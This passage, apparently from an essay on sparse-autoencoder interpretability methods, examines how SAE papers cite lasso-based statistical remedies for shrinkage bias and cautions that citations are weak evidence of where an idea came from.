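SAE researchers recognised early on that statisticians already knew about this bias. A 2024 write-up of measurements on Pythia-70m compared it with the lasso's and cited Belloni and Chernozhukov on refitting after the lasso, noting that this approach mirrors the write-up's own fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues cited the relaxed lasso. Chaudhry and colleagues went furthest, building their method on Zou's adaptive lasso and the elastic net.

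Other papers cite the lasso when discussing shrinkage but take their remedies from other research. The reference list of O'Neill and colleagues includes Robert Tibshirani's 1996 paper and least angle regression but none of the statistical corrections for shrinkage. The remedies they list, including the Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, all come from neural-network research. Cui and colleagues also credit Tibshirani when they mention shrinkage and then discuss remedies from the autoencoder literature, as do Chen and colleagues. Wu and colleagues cite the lasso as the standard form of sparse coding. Jacquier and colleagues use a penalty that resembles the adaptive lasso but don't cite that method.

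Some SAE methods have a documented origin outside regression. TopK comes from the k-sparse autoencoder, and p-annealing comes from compressed sensing. For the JumpReLU function, Chen and colleagues cite 2019 work by Erichson and colleagues as well as the 2024 SAE paper. The Gated SAE resembles least squares after the lasso, and the tanh penalty resembles SCAD, but we can't tell from the resemblance whether their developers knew the regression methods.

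Citations are weak evidence of where an idea came from. Researchers can learn a method from a course or a colleague and not cite it, so a missing citation doesn't prove independent discovery. They can also cite work that they didn't draw on. The remark that refitting "mirrors" the fine-tuning of SAEs, for example, could have been written by researchers who noticed the similarity only after developing their own method.
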